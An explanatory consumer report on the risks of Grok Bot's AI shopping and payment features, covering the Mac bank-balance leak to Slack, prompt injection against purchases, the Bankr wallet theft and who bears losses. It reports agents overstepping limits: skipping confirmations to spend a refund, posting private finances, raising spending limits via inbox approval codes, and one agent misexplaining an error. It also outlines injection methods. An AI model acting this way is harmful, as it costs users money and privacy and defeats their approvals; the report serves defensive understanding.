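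No theft through Grok Bot's Link payments, or through PayBox in Grok, appears to be on record as of early December 2026. This is only modest reassurance, because both integrations are about three months old and victims of card fraud often can't tell where the thief got their card number.

### Every Bot can use every login

A user's Bots share website logins. Suppose a user has one Bot for shopping and another that sorts customers' emails at work. If the shopping Bot is signed in to Target, where the user has saved a card, the work Bot will also be signed in when it opens Target's website. SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* also lists command-line credentials, the login keys for tools that run on typed commands, among the things all of a user's Bots can reach.

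According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security*, a Bot acts as the signed-in user and can never have more access than that person. This limit is weak in a personal account, because the person usually has access to everything.

Connectors are somewhat safer than browser logins. Cursor keeps their access tokens on its own servers, so a Bot can use a connected service without receiving the token. A thief who copied the cloud computer's files wouldn't get the token either. But a Bot could still use the connector to fetch the user's data and send it to the wrong place.

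Link's single-use card removes one danger of a shared computer, because a card number left in a file can't be used after the purchase. A second Bot would normally need the user's approval to get a new card.

Neither protection covers money that the Bot can spend without Link, such as a saved card, a gift card balance or store credit. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) ("AI agents leak personal data and buy without permission") describes a shopper, Annika Benning, who only wanted an agent to look for a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent skipped the usual confirmation step and placed an order with the money from the refund. The article doesn't name the agent. If Grok Bot did the same at a shop where the user had credit, Link would not receive a request that the user could deny.

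Deleting a Bot doesn't sign it out of anything. The files and browser sessions stay on the computer, which also keeps them while it sleeps. Even a reset from the desktop app preserves the synced data. To cut off a Bot's access, the user should:

1. Pause or delete the Bot's routines.
2. Sign out of shops and banks in the cloud computer's browser.
3. Uninstall connectors and revoke their access in the connected services.
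4. Delete sensitive files from the computer's workspace folder.
5. Delete the Bot.

### Bank balances in a company Slack channel

On 26 September Grok Bot gained a Finance integration. Users can link their bank, card and investment accounts and ask the Bot to help manage them, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). Grok Bot connects to these accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026).

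Within about a week, a Bot had shown a user's finances to his colleagues. Shane Mac, a tech founder and chief executive, wrote on X that an agent had posted his personal bank balances in his company's Slack "last Thursday", probably 1 October. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Mac's screenshots of his subsequent conversation with Grok Bot. The Bot had posted a "monthly financial audit" in a channel for the company's executives, itemizing his spending, including card payments and the septic drains for a home gym in a barn. The post appeared under Mac's own name, as one would expect from a Bot that acts as its user.

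When Mac complained, the Bot took the blame and said it was checking the channel and would delete the post if it was still there. Deleting a post limits the damage but doesn't undo the disclosure to colleagues who have already read it.

There are two published explanations for the leak. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, connects it to agents sharing one cloud computer. InternetUA blames confusion between chat names. Both could be right. The shared computer may have let a Bot with Slack access reach the bank data, and the Bot may then have picked the wrong channel.

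It is less clear how the Bot got the bank data. The Finance integration is the obvious candidate because it was only about five days old. But a Bot can also read a bank's website if the user has signed in, and the Link plugin can read balances and transactions.

SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Ancell's article suggests that Mac should have read the fine print, which is only partly fair given how the company's marketing describes the Bots' computers.

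Neither a single-use card nor Link's approval step could have prevented this leak, because the Bot didn't buy anything. A rule requiring the Bot to ask before posting in Slack might have prevented it. The Bot probably posted the message through a plugin call, which Auto Review covers, but Mac would still have had to notice the wrong channel on the approval card.

Keeping a Bot that works in a company's Slack away from personal bank accounts is safer. SpaceXAI assigns one computer to each user account, so two Bots on the same account share a computer. Using two accounts should separate them, but requires paying for a second subscription. Most shoppers can more easily leave their bank unconnected, since a Bot doesn't need their balance to make a purchase.

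*Smashing Security podcast #491* (Cluley, 2026) reports that Bank of America has asked customers to stop giving their banking passwords to AI assistants. A Bot with someone's password could move money as well as read account information, which would make a mistake like the one in Mac's case much more expensive.

### Musk's advice to send a photo of a credit card

On 10 October Musk recommended a way to pay that bypasses most of these protections. He said users only had to send a photo of their credit card in the chat, and Grok Bot would search the web for the best price and place the order. 快科技, which dates the post to 11 October in China, reports a reply from OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux, who joked about leaving the card in the replies and attached a picture of a made-up one.

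According to Raw Story's *'Just canceled your order'* (2026), Musk posted about asking Grok Bot to find "the most fun Lego Star Wars kits for young kids" and order them, adding, "As easy as that." The Bot bought five items for $241.34 from LEGO's website.

The screenshot that Musk shared with more than 240 million followers contained more than the toys. The Yeshiva World's *AI DEMO BACKFIRES* lists what was visible:

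- a shipping address in Texas
- a billing address
- an email address
- the order number
- the last four digits of an American Express card

People quickly mocked Musk, with some calling him a "true genius", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Shows Off Grok's Online Shopping Skills* (2026). Raw Story's headline quotes the joke "Just canceled your order". International Cyber Digest, an account that covers cybersecurity, mocked the decision to broadcast an address to so many people. In *Brain Genius Elon Musk Posts Private Info To X App*, published in the car magazine Jalopnik, Marquis (2026) treated the episode as another reason not to let AI do the shopping. Musk denied that it was a home address and described it as a place to receive mail, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026).

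Musk chose to post these details, so Grok Bot didn't leak them, and The Yeshiva World knew of no specific threat that resulted. The joke about canceling the order still points to a real risk, since some shops let anyone with an order number and an email address look up a purchase. A scammer can also use those details to write a convincing message about a "delivery problem". An agent that reports back in a chat puts all these details on one screen, so cropping screenshots before sharing them is safer.

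The demonstration is also weak evidence that Grok Bot can shop by itself. As The Yeshiva World notes, the screenshot doesn't show whether Musk had to step in or approve the payment. A shop's receipt normally shows the card it charged, and the single-use card in Stripe's sample is a Visa. The American Express digits may therefore mean that Musk used an ordinary card instead of one from Link, but this is a guess.

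### What a card photo exposes

A photo of a card gives the Bot the real card number and expiry date, and may also show the security code. The number still works after the purchase.

Suppose the user is buying the $131 shoes. A thief who copied a Link card before the Bot used it could try to spend up to $131. A thief who got a photo of a credit card with $5,000 available could try to spend all of it, today or next month, until the bank or the cardholder noticed. That thief wouldn't need approval from Link, because the payment wouldn't go through Link.

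Musk's advice also conflicts with SpaceXAI's own guidance. *Grok Bot security* says the Bot hands the computer to the user for payment steps and doesn't type the credentials. The older version of *Approvals, security, and privacy* tells users to complete payment confirmations themselves. The newer version lets the Bot pay with a saved card, but still has the user store the card in Vault rather than in the chat.

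When a Bot uses a secure request to ask for a secret, the app masks the answer, leaves it out of the transcript and doesn't show it to the AI model. SpaceXAI offers this only for supported connections. By contrast, a photo in the chat has to reach a model that can read the number, and that model may belong to another company. SpaceXAI says model providers don't keep prompts or outputs, except material that their safety systems flag.

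It is unclear how long SpaceXAI itself would keep the photo. The Yeshiva World cites an xAI privacy policy under which the company may keep images that users share and use information to train its models. Under the policy, the company generally removes deleted conversations within 30 days, with some exceptions. However, that policy may not apply, because Grok Bot follows the data settings of the user's Cursor account. Grok Bot requires data storage, but users who don't want their data used for training can check the setting in their Cursor account.

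SpaceXAI has collected too much data before. In July a researcher found that Grok Build, its coding assistant, was sending entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The repositories may have contained passwords and access keys, and SpaceXAI promised to delete the data. The incident shows that a company's tools can send it more data than customers realize, though Grok Build is a different product and this doesn't show that Grok Bot mishandles photos.

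Anyone who has already sent a photo of their card can delete the message and ask the bank for a new card number. For the next purchase, using Link takes little more effort than sending a photo, and the Bot does the same shopping either way.

### How text on a web page could redirect a purchase

Ordinary shopping software keeps commands separate from content, so a customer review can't change the delivery address. An AI agent receives both the user's instruction and the shop's page as text, and the model has to determine which parts are instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model is likely to mistake for an instruction.

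The text could be in a product description, a review, an email or a part of the page that people can't see. A fake deal, such as those in Manic's Christmas test, persuades the agent that a bad product is a good way to do its job. An injection tries to give the agent a different job. An attacker could aim to change several parts of a shoe order:

| Attacker's change | What Link's spend request would show | Where else the user might notice |
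|---|---|---|
| Item: a poor imitation from the same shop at the same price | The right seller and amount | The cart on the shop's page |
| Seller: a fake shop | The fake shop's name and web address, if the Bot reports them correctly | The address bar in the Bot's browser |
| Recipient: a stranger's delivery address | Nothing, unless the Bot mentions the address | The cart and the order confirmation |
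| Amount: a higher price or quantity | The higher total | The cart |
| Data: the user's address or bank details sent to an outsider | No request at all | An Auto Review card, if the check recognizes the problem |

Link protects best against a higher price because the card has a spending limit. It is less useful when the amount stays the same, since an agent influenced by an attacker could describe exactly the shoes the user wanted in its spend request.

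With PayBox, a changed recipient is the worst case because the transfer is usually final. The approval screen shows the destination address, but if Grok copied that address from a malicious page, the chat and the approval screen will show the same wrong address. To catch the error, the user needs to compare it with an address the recipient provided through another channel.

People can miss an agent's errors even when there is no attack. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) reports that an agent, which the article doesn't name, put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart of an investor, Matt Smith, who checked out and received all 72. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list, but the list didn't include eggs. One wrong digit in a delivery address would be much harder to spot than four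 cartons of eggs.

### SpaceXAI's defenses against prompt injection

*Grok Bot security* describes several layers of defense:

- Grok Bot marks outside content as untrusted when it presents that content to the model.
- Auto Review checks the Bot's actions against the user's request "when enforcement is on".
- A network policy can limit which websites the computer reaches.
- Approvals let the user stop individual actions.
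- Per-user isolation separates each user's computer from other users' computers.

SpaceXAI says these controls "reduce, but do not eliminate, risk from malicious content", and gives this as another reason to require approval for important actions.

These protections do less for an individual shopper, who can't set a network policy. Individuals can use Auto Review, but SpaceXAI's wording doesn't make clear whether they get the same check against their request. Isolation between users doesn't stop one of a person's Bots from using a login that another Bot needed. The main defenses left are the untrusted label, which depends on the model, and approvals, which depend on the user.

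If a company limits its Bots to a strict list of allowed websites, the computer can't connect to an unknown site, even if an injection makes a Bot try to send bank details there. The attacker could still try to send the data through an allowed service, such as email or Slack, and SpaceXAI doesn't offer a dedicated tool for detecting sensitive data as it leaves.

### What researchers have demonstrated

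*AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests* (Jones, 2026) describes the test most relevant to payments, which came from Cornell Tech and Yale. It reports that agents could raise the spending limits on crypto wallets because they had access to the approval emails. The limits were supposed to keep a human in charge, but an agent with access to its owner's inbox can read any confirmation code sent there.

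This weakness should not carry over directly to Link or PayBox, because their approvals depend on the user's device, not an inbox. But Grok Bot often has access to Gmail, and many shops and banks send login codes by email, so a user who connects an inbox may also give the Bot the second step of those logins. Codes from an app or a hardware key are safer, provided the user doesn't let the Bot use them freely.

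In another demonstration, the security company Adversa AI showed in August how an attacker could steal a user's full chat history from the Grok chatbot without the user clicking on anything (Paganini, 2026, *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft*). The attack hid its instructions in encrypted text to get past the model's safeguards.

PayBox came to Grok eight days after that article appeared, so the demonstration didn't test payments. An attacker with a stolen chat history couldn't approve a transfer without the passkey. But the history could reveal how much crypto the user owns and where they are flying next month. It would also include any card photo sent in a Grok chat, which is another good reason to keep card numbers out of chats. It is unclear whether the attack still works.

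Neither demonstration provides a success rate for attacks on Grok's payments, and there appears to be no independent test of prompt injection against Grok Bot's purchases or PayBox in Grok. Manic's fake-deal test comes closest, but it measured susceptibility to false offers more than obedience to an attacker's instructions. A useful test would place harmless injected text on copies of real shops, run the same purchase hundreds of times, and count how often the Bot changed the order and how often the user approved the changed order.

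### The theft from Grok's Bankr wallet

The only documented theft from a wallet linked to Grok happened in May, before Grok Bot or PayBox existed. The attacker took 3 billion DRB, a crypto token, from the wallet, which was on the Base network. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value at $150,000 to $200,000, and TodayOnChain gives about $174,000 at the time of the transfer.

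Bankr, a service that carries out crypto transactions in response to posts on X, had created the wallet. It automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with it, as Grok's had. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr's developer explained that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's controlled the wallet. In effect, a chatbot that answers strangers in public had authority to spend money.

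The attacker first gave the wallet an NFT, a unique crypto token, that unlocked Bankr's transfer functions. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that a reply in Morse code on X then led the AI to authorize the transfer. Bankr acted on the result as if it were a genuine order, and the attacker quickly moved and sold the tokens.

The attacker didn't need the wallet's private key, so splitting the key into shares, as PayBox does, wouldn't have prevented the theft. A spending limit would have reduced the loss, and requiring approval on a person's own device could have stopped the theft.

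Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had come back, which would be about $139,000 of the $174,000, and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. A group called the DRB Task Force disputes Bankr's account of the return and claims that the attacker offered to give money back only after community members had obtained the attacker's personal details. CryptoSlate points out that the recovery depended on coordination after the transfer rather than limits set before it.

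Bankr has since disabled actions triggered by replies on X. It also offers access keys with specific permissions and lets users restrict which IP addresses can use their account.

PayBox requires a connected account and, in Always Ask mode, the user's passkey for every transaction, so the theft doesn't show that PayBox is unsafe. Autonomous mode is closer to the Bankr setup because Grok can spend within the limits without a person reviewing each payment. If a user turns it on, a prompt injection could cost them everything the limits allow.

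## Who bears the loss

If Grok Bot buys the wrong thing, the customer usually pays for it unless the shop accepts a return. Cursor's terms put the loss on the customer. Link won't refund a purchase because the agent chose badly, and refers the customer to the agent's maker. US law protects people well against card thieves, and credit-card users against shops that don't deliver, but it probably offers little protection when their own agent makes a mistake.

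### The Grok Bot terms

Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make the customer solely responsible for everything a Bot does, including actions the customer never intended or authorized. The company is liable for a resulting charge only to the extent that its own gross negligence or willful misconduct directly caused it. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care. It almost certainly wouldn't cover a Bot ordering the wrong size, but it might cover leaving a fault unfixed for weeks when the company knew it was causing duplicate orders.

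The terms describe approvals and automated review as "aids only", and the company accepts no liability when they fail to stop an action. Switching on every safeguard therefore doesn't strengthen a customer's claim under the contract.

These terms supplement a main agreement, which can vary depending on who sold the subscription. For customers of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, that agreement is the *Terms of Service*, which limits Anysphere's total liability to six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who had paid Anysphere $30 a month could recover at most $180. The agreement also excludes all liability for beta products, and Grok Bot was in beta until 2 November.

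Few customers would sue Anysphere over an $80 purchase. A customer who wants to sue must first send a notice and allow 45 days for a settlement. The case then goes to a court in one of two Texas counties. Customers can't join a class action, and they have one year to bring a federal claim and two years to bring a state claim.

Courts don't always enforce such terms. On 22 October a federal judge in California refused to send a dispute over SuperGrok subscriptions to private arbitration, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports. The customer, Devin Rose, had created a free Grok account in March 2025, and the judge found that the sign-up page didn't display notice of its terms clearly enough. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the company had already lost a similar argument in another case, Skaggs.

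The reasoning could also help a Grok user avoid a limit on liability if they signed up through the same page. It helps Grok Bot users less, because they sign in through Cursor. A customer who isn't bound by the terms still has to prove that the company owes them money.

The two contracts behind a Grok Bot purchase also differ on permitted use. Cursor's terms permit use for "internal business purposes", while Link's let customers connect an agent only for personal use unless Stripe agrees otherwise. Cursor's terms also provide for individuals acting on their own behalf, so neither company seems likely to refuse a claim over a pair of shoes because of this difference. A small business that buys office supplies through Link has more reason to worry about a refused claim.

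### What Link refunds

Link sorts complaints by their cause:

| Problem | Whom Link tells the user to contact | Can Link refund it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge, charge after the agent was disconnected, or charge without the user's biometric approval | Link | Possibly |
| Missing, damaged or wrongly shipped item | The shop, then Link if the shop doesn't reply within 48 hours | Case by case |
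| Agent chose the wrong product, shop or option | The agent's maker | No |

As the last row shows, Link refers a customer who gets the wrong product to the agent's maker, whose terms make the customer responsible.

Link gives customers 120 days from the transaction to request a refund, according to its help page, and limits each refund to $500 or the original amount, whichever is less. If Link mistakenly charged Kate twice for her $758 flight, it would refund only $500 of the second charge, and she would have to seek the other $258 through her bank. She would also have to go to Link first, because Link won't review a charge that the customer has already disputed with a bank.

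Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 20 October, hold customers responsible for an agent's purchases as if they had made them personally. This applies even if the cause was a bug, a hallucination or a misread instruction, but not if it was a technical failure by Stripe itself. The terms also exclude all purchases by a connected agent from Link's own protection against unauthorized transactions.

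Link's separate purchase protection lasts 90 days and covers eligible purchases from select merchants, according to The Paypers. According to Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections*, it is an insurance benefit for US residents, and Stripe owes the customer nothing if the insurer refuses to pay.

An April 2024 version of Stripe's *Guide to Benefits Coverage Terms* lists three benefits: damage and theft protection, price protection and return protection. Return protection is the most useful of the three after an agent's mistake, because it normally pays when a shop won't take back an unwanted item. It is unclear whether the current insurance covers purchases made with an agent's single-use card. When Link creates a separate card for a purchase, customers lose the rewards and benefits of their own card, so they can't count on its extended warranty.

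### Musk's promise to make users whole

Musk has publicly promised more than any of these contracts provides. On 26 August, an X user was considering letting Grok Bot track spending, pay bills and move money from a bank account, despite a partner's strong objections. Musk replied, "Try it out. If Grok Bot messes up, we will make you whole." Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise* (2026) compared this promise with SpaceXAI's consumer terms, which generally limited its liability to the greater of the fees paid or $100.

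Musk repeated the promise in October to a user who had booked a flight by giving the agent a photo of a credit card. This time he said SpaceX would fully compensate the user if Grok made a mistake with a purchase or leaked the card details, which he said hadn't happened yet. RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026) ("Elon Musk gives guarantees about Grok that SpaceX does not consider") reported on 15 October that SpaceX had been asked about the promise but hadn't confirmed it.

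As of early December, there appears to be no record of a claims procedure or a paid claim. The Grok Bot terms still had no compensation clause on 24 November, almost six weeks after that report.

A public promise can be legally binding. In 1893 an English court made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay a customer the £100 it had offered in an advertisement to anyone who caught influenza after using its product. In 1999 a US court refused to make Pepsi deliver a fighter jet featured in its commercial, because no reasonable viewer would have taken the offer seriously. Musk's promise looks more like the smoke ball offer, since he invited someone to take a real risk and said who would cover the loss.

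But a customer would face several obstacles. Musk was replying to particular users and never said who qualifies, what counts as a mistake or how much SpaceX would pay. Anysphere's terms also include a clause stating that they are the entire agreement with the customer. That clause may not override a promise about SpaceX, a different company, but SpaceX could argue that the customer accepted the written terms and knew the risk.

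The promise is probably more useful as leverage than in court. Refunding an $80 purchase would cost SpaceX very little, and refusing could embarrass its chief executive. A user can save a dated screenshot of the post and attach it to a complaint, but the post isn't a good reason to risk money they can't afford to lose.

### What US law covers

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, maintains two separate rules for card payments. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. The most important differences are these:

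| Situation | Credit card | Debit card or bank account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a lost or stolen card | The customer loses at most $50 | At most $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 after that |
| A thief uses only the card number | The customer loses nothing | Nothing, if the customer reports it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement |
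| Goods never arrive, or differ from what the shop agreed to send | The customer can dispute the charge within 60 days of the statement | Regulation E gives no such right, though the card network's rules often let the bank recover the money |
| The bank is investigating | The customer can withhold the disputed amount | The money has already left the account, but the bank must usually return it provisionally if it needs more than 10 business days |

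Someone who waits more than 60 days to report debit-card theft can lose much more, because Regulation E doesn't limit their losses from later transfers that a timely report would have prevented. Many banks promise customers zero liability for fraud, but these policies are voluntary and can have conditions.

Credit cards are therefore the safer choice for an agent's purchases, especially from an unfamiliar shop. Link complicates this slightly, because it charges the user's card and the shop charges Link's card. If the goods never arrive, the user's bank could object that Link still provided its payment service.

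The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation Z covers a similar arrangement, in which a customer uses a credit card to fund an internet payment service that pays the shop. The customer can still dispute undelivered goods if the card is charged at the time of the purchase and for the same amount. An ordinary Link purchase should meet both conditions. If a bank refuses the dispute, the customer can quote the commentary.

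### Whether an agent's mistake counts as authorized

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. Regulation Z uses a similar test for credit cards, and neither regulation was written with AI agents in mind.

The nearest comparison in the CFPB's commentary is a customer who gives their card to a family member or coworker. If that person spends more than agreed, the customer has to pay, at least until they tell the bank that the person may no longer use the card. If the same reasoning applies to Grok Bot, a customer who asked for one pair of shoes and got two would have to pay for both.

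The argument that software isn't a person and so can't hold authority probably doesn't help the customer, because the obvious alternative is to treat the agent as a tool, in which case the customer made the purchase. The federal E-SIGN Act allows software to form a contract as long as its action is legally attributable to the person it binds. Stripe's terms try to settle attribution in advance by having customers agree that an agent's transactions bind them.

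Prompt injection is a harder case. The commentary on Regulation E counts a transfer as unauthorized if a thief obtained the customer's card or login by fraud. An attacker who hijacks a Bot never obtains the card but decides where the money goes, and the customer gets nothing from the transfer. A court could reasonably call that theft. The bank could reply that the customer approved the payment with a passkey.

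The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, doesn't let customers sign away their rights under it. If the act covers a payment that an attacker caused, Stripe's exclusion of agents' purchases shouldn't remove that protection. It therefore makes sense to report such a payment to the bank as fraud even if Link has refused a refund.

No US court or federal regulator appears to have decided how these rules apply to a consumer's AI agent. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for public comment on securing AI agents against threats such as hijacking. This work may eventually reduce the number of bad purchases, but it doesn't determine who pays for them.

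### The agent buys the wrong $80 item

Suppose a user asks for a 30-liter backpack. Grok Bot puts the 20-liter model in the cart, and the user approves $80 without noticing.

The user should start by contacting the shop quickly, because it may be able to cancel the order before it ships. If it can't, the user has to rely on the return policy. If the shop charges $9 for return shipping, the user loses $9 and gets $71 back. If the sale was final, the user will probably have to keep or resell the backpack.

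The order confirmation is the most useful evidence because it shows whose mistake this was. If it lists a 30-liter backpack and the shop shipped a smaller one, the shop has to correct the error, and a credit-card customer can dispute the charge. If it lists the 20-liter model, the shop delivered what the Bot ordered. A bank would probably reject a dispute in that case, and Link won't review one.

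The user can still complain to Grok Bot's support team. They should save the original instruction, the Bot's description of the backpack, the text of the spend request and the action log in Link. Together, these records can prove that the Bot ignored the instruction. They may also show that the user never specified a size, which would make the complaint much weaker.

Grok Bot may handle complaints about itself. SpaceXAI (2026) describes rebuilding joint support for its own products and Cursor's around Grok Bot, which resolves some tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30. A user seeking compensation would do well to ask for a person to review the request and to mention Musk's promise. A refund would be a gesture of goodwill, and no public record shows how often the company gives one.

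### The seller sends nothing

This leaves the customer much better off, particularly with a credit card. Suppose Grok Bot orders the $131 shoes on 10 December and they never arrive.

The first step is to write to the shop and ask for delivery or a refund. A Federal Trade Commission rule requires online sellers to ship within the time they promised, or within 30 days if they didn't give one. A seller that can't must let the customer either agree to a delay or cancel for a full refund. The rule helps when a genuine shop is slow to ship, but a fake shop will ignore it.

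If the shop doesn't answer within 48 hours, Link offers to review the case, but its help page doesn't list missing goods among the grounds for a refund, so the customer may do better with the bank. A customer who waits for Link could also miss the bank's deadline. If the bank sends the statement on 5 January, it must receive the credit-card dispute by 6 March, while Link accepts requests until 9 April.

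The user should keep:

- the order confirmation, with the promised delivery date and address
- the shop's page for the shoes, since a fake shop may soon disappear
- all messages to and from the shop
- any tracking information
- the statement entry, which may begin with "LNKAGNT*" under Stripe's newer terms

The customer should send the dispute to the card issuer in writing. The issuer must acknowledge it within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. A credit-card customer with good records should get the full $131 back. A debit-card customer has a fair chance under the card network's rules, and someone who paid from a bank account through Link has the weakest position.

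The address on the confirmation can change the outcome. If Grok Bot gave the shop an old address and the courier delivered the shoes there, the shop can prove that it sent them to the address it was given. The loss then results from the Bot's mistake, as with the backpack.

### A thief uses a photographed card number

Suppose a user sends a photo of a card in the chat, and a thief later spends $900 with the card number. The user should first call the issuing bank, at the phone number on the back of the card, and ask it to block the card. Link can't help because the thief didn't use its wallet.

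With a credit card, the user should lose nothing. Under the CFPB's commentary, a card issuer can't hold the customer liable when a thief orders online with only the number, the expiry date and the security code. A debit card customer who reports the loss promptly should also get the $900 back, but may be short of money in the meantime. Sending the photo was careless, but under Regulation E a bank can't use a customer's carelessness to increase their liability.

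The bank needs a list of the false charges, the date the user noticed them and a record of the call. The user should also take a screenshot of the chat, with most of the card number covered, before deleting the photo. The screenshot would matter in a claim against SpaceX.

Such a claim would be difficult, even though Musk's October promise mentions leaked card details. The user would have to prove that the card number leaked from Grok Bot and not from one of the many shops that had it. If the bank has already refunded the $900, little remains to compensate apart from any overdraft fees and lost time.

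The result could be different if Grok Bot itself spent the $900 on something the user didn't want. The user gave it the card, so the bank could treat the Bot like the family member who overspent.

### Crypto goes to the wrong address

Losses from crypto transfers are the hardest to recover. For example, a Grok user might approve a transfer of 200 USDC through PayBox to a stranger's address.

Only the recipient can send the money back, so the user should first try to contact whoever controls the address. A block explorer can sometimes identify it as a deposit address at an exchange, which may be able to contact its customer or return the money. The user can then ask MoonPay's support team for help, though it can't reverse the transfer. If a thief supplied the address, the user should also file a police report, which may help get the tokens frozen.

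The user should save the transaction hash, both addresses, the network, the chat with Grok and PayBox's log of the approval. The log matters most. If the approval screen showed one address and PayBox sent the money to another, MoonPay's software was at fault and the user has grounds for complaint. If the addresses match, the user approved the transfer that PayBox made.

In that case the loss would probably be total, because no compensation scheme covers PayBox, according to MoonPay's terms. The company behind PayBox is in the British Virgin Islands, so suing it over 200 USDC would be expensive.

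US payment law probably won't help either. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed to interpret Regulation E as covering some stablecoin payments and crypto wallets, but it withdrew the proposal that May. Even under the proposal, a transfer the owner approved with a passkey would have been hard to call unauthorized.

A claim against SpaceXAI faces similar problems. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the chatbot, send disputes to Texas courts and include a class-action waiver. Musk's October promise was about purchases and leaked card details, and his August promise was about Grok Bot, so neither clearly covers a crypto transfer that Grok prepared.

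A user who sends USDC to their own PayBox address on the wrong Ethereum-compatible network can often recover it, because the same private key usually controls the money there. They may be able to switch networks in PayBox, or export the key to another wallet, and send the USDC back for a network fee.
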